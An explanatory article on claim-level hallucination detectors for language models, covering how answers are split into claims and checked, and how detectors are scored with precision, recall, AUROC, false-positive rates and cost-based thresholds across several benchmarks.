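# Measuring hallucination detectors: claim-level false positives, abstention and repeated trials

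## How a claim-level detector works and how it can be wrong

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text whether or not the facts in it are right. Researchers call the false or unfounded parts hallucinations. A long answer may contain dozens of factual statements, most of them sound and a few invented, so a reader learns little about which parts to trust from one verdict on the whole answer. A claim-level hallucination detector splits the answer into separate statements, checks each one, and flags those it finds false or unsupported. A company can run a detector on every answer before a customer sees it. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes this use for chatbots. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from documents that a search step has just fetched.) Model developers also use detectors to measure how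 often a new model makes errors. Detectors make mistakes too, so anyone who publishes a figure for a detector's quality has to decide which mistakes to count.

### Two standards for a sound claim

A hallucination is a claim in a model's output that is false or that lacks support in the evidence it should rest on. Faithfulness means that a given source supports the claim, and factual correctness means that the claim is true of the world. Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, that a claim can meet either standard and fail the other.

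Suppose an assistant answers staff questions from a company handbook. The handbook correctly lists 25 days of annual leave. It also lists the head office as being in Lyon, but the company moved it to Paris last spring. The claim "staff get 25 days of leave" is faithful and correct. "The head office is in Lyon" is faithful but incorrect, "the head office is in Paris" is correct but unfaithful, and "staff get 30 days of leave" is neither faithful nor correct. A detector that checks claims only against the handbook will pass the Lyon claim and flag the Paris one.

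That can be the right behaviour. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose faithfulness in *RT4CHART*. For example, when a customer asks what a subscription plan includes, the company's own documentation is the authority, and what a model remembers from training may describe another plan or an older one. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) also asked whether a named source, in their case Wikipedia, supports a statement, rather than whether the statement is true outright, partly because sources conflict.

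### One answer, step by step

Most later designs build on FActScore. Min and colleagues had language models write short biographies, broke each biography into "atomic facts" (short sentences with one piece of information each), and computed the percentage that Wikipedia supported. The ChatGPT of early 2023 scored 58%. Human annotators did the scoring at first, at about $4 per biography, and the team then automated it with language models. Later systems kept the same sequence of steps but changed how nearly every step is done.

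An example from Yu and colleagues shows the sequence. A user asks about the rules for a free trial. The documents contain four relevant sentences: only the free-trial plan qualifies for a promotional extension; only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity first; the trial lasts 14 days; and eligible users may request one seven-day extension. The assistant replies in one sentence, which the detector splits into five claims.

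| Claim in the answer | What the documents contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Only new users are eligible | Contradicted |
| Verification is not required | Users must verify their identity | Contradicted |
| The trial lasts 14 days | The same figure | Supported |
| Verified new users can get one 7-day extension | Support spread over three sentences | Supported |
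| The trial includes priority email support | Nothing on the subject | Undetermined |

Here, a language model splits the answer into claims. It receives only the answer, so the documents cannot influence how it words the claims, and it is instructed to keep negations, quantities and dates. Losing the "not" from the claim about verification would reverse its meaning. Google Cloud instead treats each sentence as one claim, so "Google was founded by Larry Page and Sergey Brin in 1975" fails as a whole because of its date. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) splits at punctuation marks and common function words without a language model, which takes 0.2% of the computing time used to write the answer.

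A detector can also split text into too many claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE, a 2024 successor to FActScore, turned one remark about a museum into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place". Their own system extracts only claims that evidence could settle and skips advice, opinion and fiction; human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time. But splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) observe in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that a statement about a plastic-bag ban in California could be divided until it yields "California exists". Where a detector stops affects every later figure because it determines how many claims there are to count.

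Each claim then has to make sense by itself. FActScore's splitter left pronouns in place and produced claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game", which is useless as a search query. Song and colleagues show the splitting model a few neighbouring sentences so that it can replace the pronoun with the name. Missing context is harder to notice when the claim still seems complete. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith argues for government regulation. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a search might find Smith opposing regulation of healthcare, and the detector would flag a claim that was correct in context. To catch such cases, they test whether adding the missing context changes the verdict. Their extraction system, Claimify, also sets aside any sentence that is still ambiguous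 after considering its context, even if part of the sentence is clear.

Next, the detector looks for evidence. Document sets are usually much longer than four sentences, so many detectors cut them into overlapping passages and compare the claim with each one. This can miss evidence that is spread across passages. In the example, the claim about the 7-day extension rests on three sentences, but each passage holds only two neighbouring sentences, so the detector finds no support in any single passage. It finds the support only in a second pass over the whole text, and a detector without that pass would have flagged a sound claim. Where there is no fixed set of documents, systems search the web. Song and colleagues send each claim to Google Search and keep up to ten results.

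The detector then gives each claim a verdict, and its treatment of inconclusive claims matters because they can be common. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55%, contradicted fewer than 3% and were inconclusive for the remaining 42% or so. The team then merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into a single "unsupported" label. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) likewise counts "insufficient information" as hallucinated. Dentan and colleagues dropped their neutral label because it caused most of the disagreements between annotators. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses a two-label checker to build training data and also adopts a checker with three labels, "True", "False" and "Not known". For an assistant that should answer only from company documents, it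 makes sense to count a claim the documents don't address as an error. On the open web, an inconclusive search may only mean that the search was poor.

A detector often labels a claim by comparing a score with a cut-off, called the threshold. The pipeline in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) keeps a claim when its estimated probability of support is at least 0.50 and sends the rest for repair. If the score instead measures how likely the claim is to be a hallucination, the same rule flags every claim above 0.50. Raising the threshold on this hallucination score produces fewer flags and lets more hallucinations through.

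Finally, the detector combines the verdicts into a result for the answer. FActScore calculates the share of claims that are supported, which would be two in five, or 40%, for the free-trial answer. Yu and colleagues flag the whole answer if any claim fails. These rules can make the same model look very different. If 2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, about 18% of ten-claim answers contain at least one error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the safety document for a model release, gives both the percentage of claims with a factual error and the percentage of responses with at least one.

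### The main kinds of detector

Detectors differ most in how they reach the verdict. Some use an entailment model, a fairly small network that takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, cut the source into passages at five different sizes, 31 passages at most, and score each claim *c* against all of them:

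score(*c*) = highest P(passage implies *c*) − highest P(passage contradicts *c*)

The two maxima may come from different passages. A claim that no passage addresses scores near zero, and if any claim scores zero or below, the detector flags the entire answer. Otherwise it takes the geometric mean of the scores, so one weak claim sharply lowers the result. The entailment model has 435 million parameters and runs on a consumer graphics card.

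Other detectors use a large language model as a judge, prompting it with the claim, usually with evidence, and asking for a verdict. OpenAI uses a judge with web access, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs the VeriScore procedure with GPT-5 as the checking model. Judges need no special training, but they cost more to run and have the weaknesses of language models. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT, as a checker, erred mostly by marking unsupported facts as supported, which made the tested models look better than they were.

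A detector can also do without evidence and measure whether the answering model agrees with itself. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, take a claim from a biography, generate questions to which it would be the answer, and have the original model answer each question three more times. They group the answers by meaning and compute the entropy, a measure of spread:

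*H* = −Σ *p*(*m*) log *p*(*m*)

Here *p*(*m*) is the share of answers with meaning *m*. If the three new answers and the original claim all agree, *H* is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, *H* is about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The claim's score is the average of *H* over its questions, and a high score marks the claim as suspect. The method catches errors that change from one attempt to the next. A misconception that the model learned in training and repeats every time will get a low score, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not suit such errors.

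The remaining family reads signals inside the answering model, which requires access to its workings. The simplest signals are the probabilities that the model assigned to the words it chose. A linear probe goes further in. It takes the hidden state **h**, the list of numbers that represents the text at some layer of the network, and computes

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and training on labelled examples sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) covers probes that run before the model has written anything as well as probes that run afterwards. Obeso and colleagues run theirs during writing, to flag invented names, dates and citations as they appear. They gave up on whole claims for this purpose, since a system can extract a claim only once the sentence is complete.

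### Four outcomes and five rates

A detector that either flags or passes each claim can produce four outcomes, whatever its method. As in a medical test, "positive" means that the detector flagged the claim.

| | Detector flags the claim | Detector passes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is a hallucination** | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| **The claim is sound** | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

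The basic rates all come from these counts:

- Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of flagged claims that really are hallucinations.
- Recall, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of all hallucinated claims that the detector flags.
- The false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of all sound claims that the detector flags.
- Prevalence, (TP + FN) / all claims, is the share of claims that are hallucinations. It describes the answering model's output and has nothing to do with the detector's skill.
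- Accuracy, (TP + TN) / all claims, is the share of claims on which the detector is right.

The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are mistaken, because both have FP as the numerator. The false-positive rate divides FP by the number of sound claims, while the share of mistaken flags, which is 1 minus precision, divides it by the number of flags. Precision in the list above is a score for the detector. The FActScore literature uses "factual precision" for a score of the answering model, which is the share of its claims that have support.

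Obeso and colleagues measured two of these rates for the web-search system that labelled their training data. They paraphrased Wikipedia passages and planted 904 errors in them. The system found 729 of the errors, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the names, dates and other details that they had left alone. Precision also depends on how many untouched details there were for each planted error, so it cannot be calculated from these two percentages alone.

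Detectors with higher recall often have lower precision. On a set of 408 answers, Yu and colleagues found that Vectara's commercial detector was right every time it flagged an answer but caught only 27% of the faulty ones. Their own detector caught 72%, with a precision of 84.5%. On a larger set, replacing the language model inside their detector raised recall from 92% to 99% but cut precision from 78% to 66%.

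These last figures count whole answers, as is common even for detectors that check each claim. Oukelmoun and colleagues' system gives a verdict on every claim, but they could score it only on answers because their test sets had no matching labels for single claims. A false-positive rate for answers can't be used as the rate for claims. Composite scores such as F1 and AUROC are also ambiguous about whether they measure answers or claims.

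### Two kinds of abstention

The table of outcomes applies only when the answer contains claims and each claim gets a verdict. The first condition fails under model abstention, when the answering model declines to answer or says that it does not know. ChatGPT abstained on 14% of the biographies that Min and colleagues requested, and FActScore averages only over the rest. Dentan and colleagues instead told their annotators to mark a refusal as correct, because it introduces no hallucination.

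Detector abstention, in which the detector gives no verdict on a claim the answering model has made, violates the second assumption. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a pipeline that checks answers against European cardiology guidelines and automatically labels claims about a particular patient "unverifiable". Sentences that Claimify sets aside as ambiguous also get no verdict. Google Cloud's tool skips sentences such as "Here is what I found.", but this is a milder case because they contain nothing to check.

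A claim without a verdict belongs in none of the four cells. Developers may still count it as passed, which adds it to the negatives, or as flagged, which adds it to the positives, and this choice can change the rates for the same detector. Abstention is measured by coverage, which is the share of questions that an answering model answers, or the share of claims on which a detector gives a verdict.

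### An assistant that answers from company documents

In an invented test, the handbook assistant now answers from the rest of the company's documents as well as the handbook. A developer collects 50 of its answers, which split into 1,000 claims, an average of 20 per answer. People who know the company check every claim by hand and find that 50 are false and 950 are sound, so the prevalence of false claims is 5%. The detector then receives the same claims and documents, without the human labels.

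## The case for one headline score

The detector in the invented test gives each of the 1,000 claims a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the claim is more likely to be a hallucination. The developer could publish a page of rates at several thresholds, but research papers usually lead with a single number. One good reason is that a single number ranks two detectors, which a pair of rates often can't do. Vectara's detector had better precision but worse recall than Yu and colleagues' detector, so those two figures don't settle which is better.

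Researchers who publish a method also don't know who will use it. A hospital might accept twenty false alarms to catch one invented dosage, while a shop running a chatbot might accept hardly any. Reporting results at one threshold means guessing how many false alarms users will accept, and an author who picks the threshold after seeing the results can pick a flattering one. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a comparison of 22 detection methods, uses a score called AUROC as its main metric because it needs no threshold and because the share of hallucinations varies between the paper's six datasets.

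### F1 and AUROC on eight claims

Suppose that eight of the assistant's claims have these scores and human labels:

| Detector's score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | false | sound | false | sound | false | sound | sound | sound |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

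With a threshold of 0.50, the detector flags the first four claims. Two of them are hallucinations, and it misses one other hallucination, so precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 4/7, or 0.57. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two, so a detector can't get a high F1 through recall alone. A detector that flagged all 1,000 claims in the full test would have 100% recall and 5% precision. Its F1 would be about 0.10, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.53.

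F1 still depends on the threshold. On the eight claims, it rises to 0.75 at a threshold of 0.35 and falls to 0.50 at 0.93. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, sets the threshold on separate validation data, which limits the scope for picking one that inflates the score. AUROC does not require choosing a threshold.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen sound claim, with ties counting as half, so it can be calculated by counting pairs. Three hallucinations and five sound claims make 15 pairs. The hallucination at 0.95 scores higher than all five sound claims, the one at 0.80 higher than four, and the one at 0.40 higher than three. The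 hallucination therefore scores higher in 12 of the 15 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

F1 ignores true negatives, which *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, calls "a fatal flaw" where both kinds of error matter. If we add 100 sound claims that all score 0.05, F1 at the 0.35 threshold stays at 0.75, although the detector has passed 100 more claims correctly. AUROC rises to 0.99, because the detector now orders 312 of 315 pairs correctly. Padding a benchmark with easy claims can therefore raise a detector's AUROC.

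Suppose instead that there are ten times as many sound claims, with the same spread of scores as the original five. AUROC stays at 0.80, while F1 at the 0.35 threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.23. AUROC is independent of prevalence in this sense, but it still depends on how hard the sound claims are to classify.

Some papers also report the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC), which *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) calls particularly valuable when one class is much rarer than the other. Like F1, PR-AUC changes with prevalence. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), the RadFlag detector had a PR-AUC of 0.73 on one model that answers questions about medical images. Random scores would have done slightly better, because 76.5% of that model's answers were hallucinations. RadFlag's AUROC was 0.37, meaning that it tended to rank sound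 answers as more suspicious than hallucinated ones.

AUROC uses only the order of the scores. If the detector divided every score by ten, AUROC would still be 0.80, but a threshold of 0.50 would flag nothing. AUROC also doesn't show where in the ranking the mistakes fall. A second detector that ranked the eight claims in the order false, false, sound, sound, sound, false, sound, sound would also get 12 of the 15 pairs right. It catches two hallucinations before its first false positive, while the first detector catches one. But it produces three false positives before it catches all three hallucinations, while the first detector produces two. Which detector is better depends on how harmful a missed hallucination is compared with a false alarm.

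Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) dispute the claim that AUROC needs no guess about costs. In *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, they argue that it implicitly weighs the two kinds of error differently for different classifiers. Their alternative, the H measure, applies the same distribution of costs to every classifier. Defenders of AUROC find that distribution unnatural, according to *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015), and justify AUROC from assumptions that involve no guessed costs. The defenders have a point about ranking, since counting pairs doesn't require costs. But a developer has to run the chosen detector at some threshold, and then only the costs of errors can decide between the two tied detectors above.

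### One pipeline for sixteen detectors

A shared metric is of little use if each team tests on different material. SelfCheckGPT, which samples several answers and looks for contradictions between them, was tested on biographies written by GPT-3. SAPLMA, a classifier that reads a model's hidden states, was first tested on two other models, using true and false statements about topics such as cities and animals.

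*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that runs 16 detectors through one pipeline. For every question, the answering model writes one main answer and five extra samples. The pipeline stores these answers with their word probabilities and hidden states, and each detector uses the data its method requires. GPT-4o-mini compares the main answer with reference answers and labels it correct, a hallucination or an abstention. The team drops the abstentions and computes AUROC on the rest. The tests cover 17 datasets, from trivia to code and tool use, and four answering models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. A smaller set of tests uses a 70-billion-parameter model.

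No family of detectors scored best everywhere. For Llama 3.2 3B, detectors that read only text averaged 0.661, those that also use word probabilities averaged 0.665, and those that use internal states averaged 0.659. The gaps within a family were much larger. MIND and CCS both use internal states but averaged 0.755 and 0.567.

Scores also varied with the task and the answering model. SAPLMA reached 0.93 on tool use with Llama 3.1 8B, but no detector scored above 0.70 on summaries with any of the four main models. PRISM, another hidden-state classifier, scored 0.80 on retrieval-augmented answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.62 on those from Llama 3.2 3B.

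AUROC also leaves out running time, so Li and colleagues measured it separately on four datasets. Perplexity, which measures only how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, had an AUROC of 0.77 and took 4.5 seconds per 100 examples. A version of SelfCheckGPT reached 0.79 and took 444 seconds.

Some of these figures are much more precise than others. MIND's score of 0.86 on one trivia set is based on 1,964 answers and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 0.88. On a coding set with 33 answers, the interval for the best of the ten detectors tested was 0.73 to 0.97.

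Li and colleagues use the full test set to decide which end of each detector's scale means "hallucination", and no AUROC in their main table is below 0.50. Such a rule would turn RadFlag's AUROC of 0.37 into 0.63. A company running a detector on new answers has no labels to help it decide which end to use.

The overall average is also an unweighted mean over 17 datasets, of which eight are question answering and only one is summarisation. For Llama 3.2 3B, MIND has the best overall average, but on summaries it scores 0.59 against 0.70 for a SelfCheckGPT variant. A company that mostly summarises documents would want to give summarisation more weight. Researchers who use AUROC don't have to guess how bad each kind of error is for users, but when they average it across datasets they are still guessing which tasks users care about.

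OpenHalDet labels whole answers, so its results don't show how well detectors judge single claims. Li and colleagues chose whole answers because they considered smaller units hard to define consistently across summaries, code and tool calls.

### MUCH, a benchmark of single claims

MUCH, the November 2025 benchmark by Dentan and colleagues, scores individual claims. Its factual questions are in English, French, Spanish and German, and each has a Wikipedia page that should contain the answer. Four small open models each wrote two short answers to every question. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 separately labelled every claim, and the team kept an answer only if the two agreed on all its claims, which left 4,873 answers with 20,751 claims. The filter removed about a quarter of the answers but 39% of the claims, so longer answers dropped out more often. It also removed many of the debatable claims, which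 probably makes the test easier than ordinary text.

Among the five tested methods that use the answering model's word probabilities, CCP, which also uses an entailment model, did best, with an AUROC of 0.772. This means it ranks a random hallucinated claim as more suspect than a random sound one about 77% of the time. CCP takes 124% of the time that the models took to write the answers. Reading off the probability of the most likely word at each step takes 0.3% of that time and has an AUROC of 0.732.

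Dentan and colleagues report a decent-looking headline score of 0.772, but they also report the best result at particular thresholds. If the detector may wrongly flag 10% of sound claims, it catches 48% of the hallucinations. If 80% of its flags must be correct, it catches 23.5%. They consider this too low for reliable use. A reader can't work out either figure from 0.772, because it is the area under a curve, and curves of many shapes have the same area.

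### A score describes a detector and a benchmark together

Even if everyone reported AUROC, a 0.77 on MUCH and a 0.80 on an OpenHalDet dataset would not show which detector is better. This is the main objection to headline scores, and Belikova and Rykov put it as a formula in October 2026. In slightly simplified notation:

S(*d*; *B*) = average over the cases in *B* of μ(Π(*d*(*x*, *y*, *E*)), ℓ)

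Each case in benchmark *B* has an input *x*, a model's output *y*, some evidence *E* and a correct label ℓ. The detector *d* takes the first three, and Π converts its result into the form the benchmark requires, for example by applying a threshold or merging verdicts on claims into one verdict on the answer. The metric μ compares the converted result with the label, and the score is the average over all cases. Changing the cases, labels, conversion or metric can therefore change the score even if the detector stays the same. This is also true of AUROC, although the formula doesn't strictly fit it because AUROC compares cases in pairs.

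In their most striking example, they score one prediction from a detector that marks stretches of text. They compare it with annotations of characters, words, named entities and sentences, using a different metric for each, and the scores range from 0.27 to 1.00.

A detector's score can depend on how much text the annotator marks and on whether the benchmark scores characters or sentences. Suppose the assistant writes "Staff get 30 days of leave" and a detector marks "30 days". If the annotator marked the same two words, the detector gets a perfect score. If the annotator marked the whole sentence, the detector has found 7 of 26 characters, and its F1 over characters is 0.42. If the benchmark scores only which sentences contain an error, the detector's score is perfect again.

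The range from 0.27 to 1.00 comes from one prediction, so it doesn't show how large the effect usually is. Belikova and Rykov also took 154 English answers that several people had annotated, and treated one person's marks as the prediction and the other people's marks as the reference. F1 for exact matches averaged 0.288 when the reference was the text that a majority had marked, but only 0.071 when it was everything that anyone had marked. With the same change, a metric of their own, which accepts any prediction inside a marked region, rose from 0.410 to 0.750. But in their own test, a detector that marked a single character in each region got a perfect score on that metric.

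For claim-level detectors, much of the trouble comes from how the text is split into claims. MUCH cuts sentences at function words and punctuation, so its claims are often fragments, but CCP's designers built it for complete statements. Dentan and colleagues therefore adapted CCP by including the eight tokens (words or pieces of words) on either side of each claim. CCP then scored 0.772 on MUCH, close to its 0.74 on another benchmark, and they concluded that the adaptation had preserved its behaviour. If Belikova and Rykov are right, the similar scores are weak evidence for that conclusion. The 0.74 came from English answers by a different model, with a language model doing the splitting, and the effects of such differences could have cancelled out.

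### What a shared pipeline fixes

Defenders of headline scores can reply that this is a case for better benchmarks. If all detectors are scored on the same answers with the same labels and metric, any difference in score must come from the detectors, how the team adapted them, or chance. This reasoning holds for comparisons within one benchmark. OpenHalDet can show that MIND beats CCS on Llama 3.2 3B's answers to a set of trivia questions, but that result doesn't establish whether the order holds for another model or for questions about a company handbook.

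*Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, November 2026) tested directly whether detector rankings carry over between models. It ran four detectors on two compressed 3-billion-parameter models under one protocol. The order nearly reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.80, and semantic entropy came last on one model and first on the other. But this evidence is weak, because the models answered only 12 and 5 of 200 questions correctly, the confidence intervals overlap, and randomly ordering four detectors would give a reversal at least this strong one time in six. PRISM's drop from 0.80 to 0.62 in OpenHalDet is a better reason to doubt that scores carry over.

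Running every detector through a shared pipeline also doesn't fix a flawed test. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that four of their six datasets put the correct and hallucinated answers together in the prompt. On one of them, HaluEval, a crude measure of word overlap between the two answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using the model at all, so a detector can score well there by picking up differences in wording. OpenHalDet avoids this flaw by having the models write new answers.

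Both studies also tested SAPLMA on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on retrieved documents, and each put all its detectors through a common procedure. Li and colleagues report an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.78, depending on the answering model. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that no method, SAPLMA included, exceeded 0.57. The studies used different answering models and different labels, which came from GPT-4o-mini in one study and from human experts in the other. A developer who had read only one of them would think the matter more settled than it is, and would learn more from running two or three candidates on the 1,000 hand-checked claims.

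## The case for reporting false positives at a fixed threshold

Suppose the developer sets a threshold and runs the detector on the 1,000 hand-checked claims, of which 50 are false and 950 are correct. If recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is 10%, the detector flags 45 false claims and 95 correct ones. Its precision is 45/140, or 32%, so about two in three flags are on correct claims. Its accuracy is 90%, while a detector that flagged nothing would score 95%.

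| Detector | True flags | False flags | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | undefined | 95% |
| 90% recall, 10% false-positive rate | 45 | 95 | 32% | 90% |
| 90% recall, 1% false-positive rate | 45 | 9 or 10 | about 83% | about 99% |

The last row describes a better detector, not the original one at a higher threshold.

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. They argue that whether such a tool is usable depends largely on its false-positive rate, because a person has to check every flag. AUROC can hide that rate because it also covers thresholds no company would use.

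A score with a higher AUROC can catch fewer hallucinations at a fixed false-positive rate. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2026) compares detection scores on trivia questions put to Mistral 7B. Lexical similarity, which measures how much wording repeated answers share, had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.82 for a version of semantic entropy. At a false-positive rate of 10%, however, semantic entropy caught 67% of the questions that led to hallucinations, and lexical similarity caught none. This can happen when many sound and unsound cases tie for the most suspicious score, because any threshold that flags one of them flags them all and can push the false-positive rate above 10%.

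### Why precision changes when the detector doesn't

*Prevalence Determines Precision*, a paper about datasets that automatic rules have labelled, gives the general formula:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR)

Here π is the prevalence and FPR the false-positive rate. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) points out that recall and the false-positive rate can carry over to new material, but precision can do so only if the prevalence stays the same. With 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, precision is 79% when 30% of claims are hallucinations, 32% when 5% are, and 8% when 1% are. If the company switches to an answering model that makes a fifth as many errors, most of the correct flags disappear and nearly all the false ones remain.

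A detector's false-positive rate is of little use without its recall. The simplest tool in Kim and colleagues' test only looks up a reference's DOI, a permanent identifier for publications. It had the lowest false-positive rate of the 13 tools, 4.3%, but caught only 22% of the invented references. If 2% of references are invented, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, about 9% of its flags would be right. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly higher false-positive rate, 5.0%, but caught 48%, so 16% of its flags would be right, the highest share among the 13. At any prevalence, ranking detectors by recall divided by false-positive rate also ranks them by precision, the share of flags that are right.

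The false-positive rate is also less stable than the formula suggests. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the genuine references in the main test, which were mostly from 2021 to 2023, but 76% of genuine references from 2024 and 2025. Kim and colleagues found that models often flagged papers newer than their training data simply because the models didn't recognise them. Rewording the prompt changed a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 7% in May to 15% in September on the same benchmark, apparently because the hosted model had changed. A published rate therefore needs to come with the test date, the prompt and a description of the text tested.

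### From claims to answers

The assistant's users read whole answers. An average answer in the test has 20 claims, 19 of them sound. If false flags are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of the 19 gets a false flag is

1 − (1 − FPR)^19

which is 86% at a false-positive rate of 10% and 17% at 1%. To keep it below 5%, the developer would need a false-positive rate of about 0.27% per claim.

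False flags often aren't independent, because one quirk of the detector can affect many claims. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), six of seven false flags from a detector of invented numbers had the same cause. The answering model had copied figures correctly from the source but written them in a form like "$X million", which the detector mishandled. A summary of a company's accounts might contain a dozen such figures, and the detector could flag them all. Technical faults have the same effect. Kim and colleagues warn that a tool may treat a failed database lookup as proof that no record exists, and so flag genuine references for as long as the database is down.

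Clustering of this kind leaves the average at 1.9 false flags per answer but concentrates them in fewer answers. In the extreme case, the detector flags every sound claim in 10% of the answers and none in the rest. If the false flags are instead spread as evenly as possible, every answer contains at least one. A claim-level rate of 10% can therefore correspond to any answer-level rate from 10% to 100%, and a claim-level rate of 1% to any from 1% to 19%. The developer can find the answer-level rate by counting how many of the 50 answers contain a false flag, and should publish it beside the claim-level rate.

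### What a false flag costs, and where to set the threshold

The damage from a false flag depends on what the company does with flags. If the system deletes flagged claims automatically, the detector in the example removes 95 correct claims along with 45 false ones. If staff check the flags, they read 140 claims to find 45 errors. *Beyond Validity* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection, says the reason to control false discoveries is that they divert limited resources in this way. If the assistant shows the flags as warnings, users who find that two in three are wrong will probably start ignoring them all, including the 45 that are right.

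Some false flags also harm a particular person. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, ran an automated reference checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations. Kim and colleagues say the conference reported a significant false-positive rate. They regard each flag as an accusation against a named author and recommend that a person review it before anyone treats it as a finding.

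These costs determine the best threshold. Let C_F be the extra cost of flagging a sound claim instead of passing it, and C_M the extra cost of passing a hallucination instead of flagging it. If a claim has probability *p* of being a hallucination, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_F and passing it has an expected cost of *p* × C_M. Flagging is cheaper when *p* × C_M is larger than (1 − *p*) × C_F, which rearranges to

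*p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

Suppose a false flag wastes €2 of staff time and a missed error costs €18 on average. The threshold is then 2/(2 + 18), or 0.10. The detector should flag a claim that has a 15% chance of being false, even though the claim is probably true.

This rule needs scores that are real probabilities, and many detectors' scores aren't. The developer can instead try several thresholds on labelled claims and add up the costs. At the original threshold, which has 90% recall, 95 false flags and 5 missed errors cost €280 per 1,000 claims, compared with €900 for having no detector. A higher threshold with 60% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would cost about €379, so the original threshold is better. But if a missed error costs only €4, the higher threshold costs about €99, while the original costs €210, slightly more than the €200 for having no detector.

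A detector's developer who doesn't know these costs can still publish recall at several false-positive rates chosen in advance, such as 0.1%, 1% and 10%, so that users can apply their own costs. Kim and colleagues add that reviewers can handle only so many flags, a practical limit that the cost rule leaves out. For example, a team with time to check 60 flags can't use a threshold that produces 140.

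### Twenty hallucinations in 1,161 peer reviews

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess each other's papers. Two experts checked 1,161 real reviews from NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, against the papers and found 20 hallucinations. The detectors gave one verdict per review, so their rates are for whole reviews, not individual claims.

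| Detector | Hallucinations found | False flags | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained for this task | 20 of 20 | 252 | 22.1% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 of 20 | 376 | 33.0% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 of 20 | 3 | 0.3% | 85% |

The trained Qwen model flagged 272 reviews and was right about 20, a precision of 7.4%. Claude flagged 20 and was right about 17, so its precision and recall are both 85%. Switching from Claude to Qwen finds three more hallucinations and adds 249 false flags, or 83 for each extra hallucination. Qwen is therefore the better choice only if missing a hallucination is more than 83 times as bad as a false flag. That could be true for a conference that would otherwise have people check all 1,161 reviews, since they would now have to check only 272. Claude is the better choice if the flags go straight to the reviewers or if nobody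 has time for 272 checks. The difference in false flags, 252 against 3, is too large to be chance, but the difference of three hallucinations easily could be, since the test had only 20.

Lin and colleagues suggest using Qwen as a first screen and leaving the final decision to a person or a stronger model. If Claude were the stronger model and gave the same verdicts as before, it would again reject the three extra hallucinations. Screening with Qwen would then reduce computing costs but not improve recall over Claude alone.

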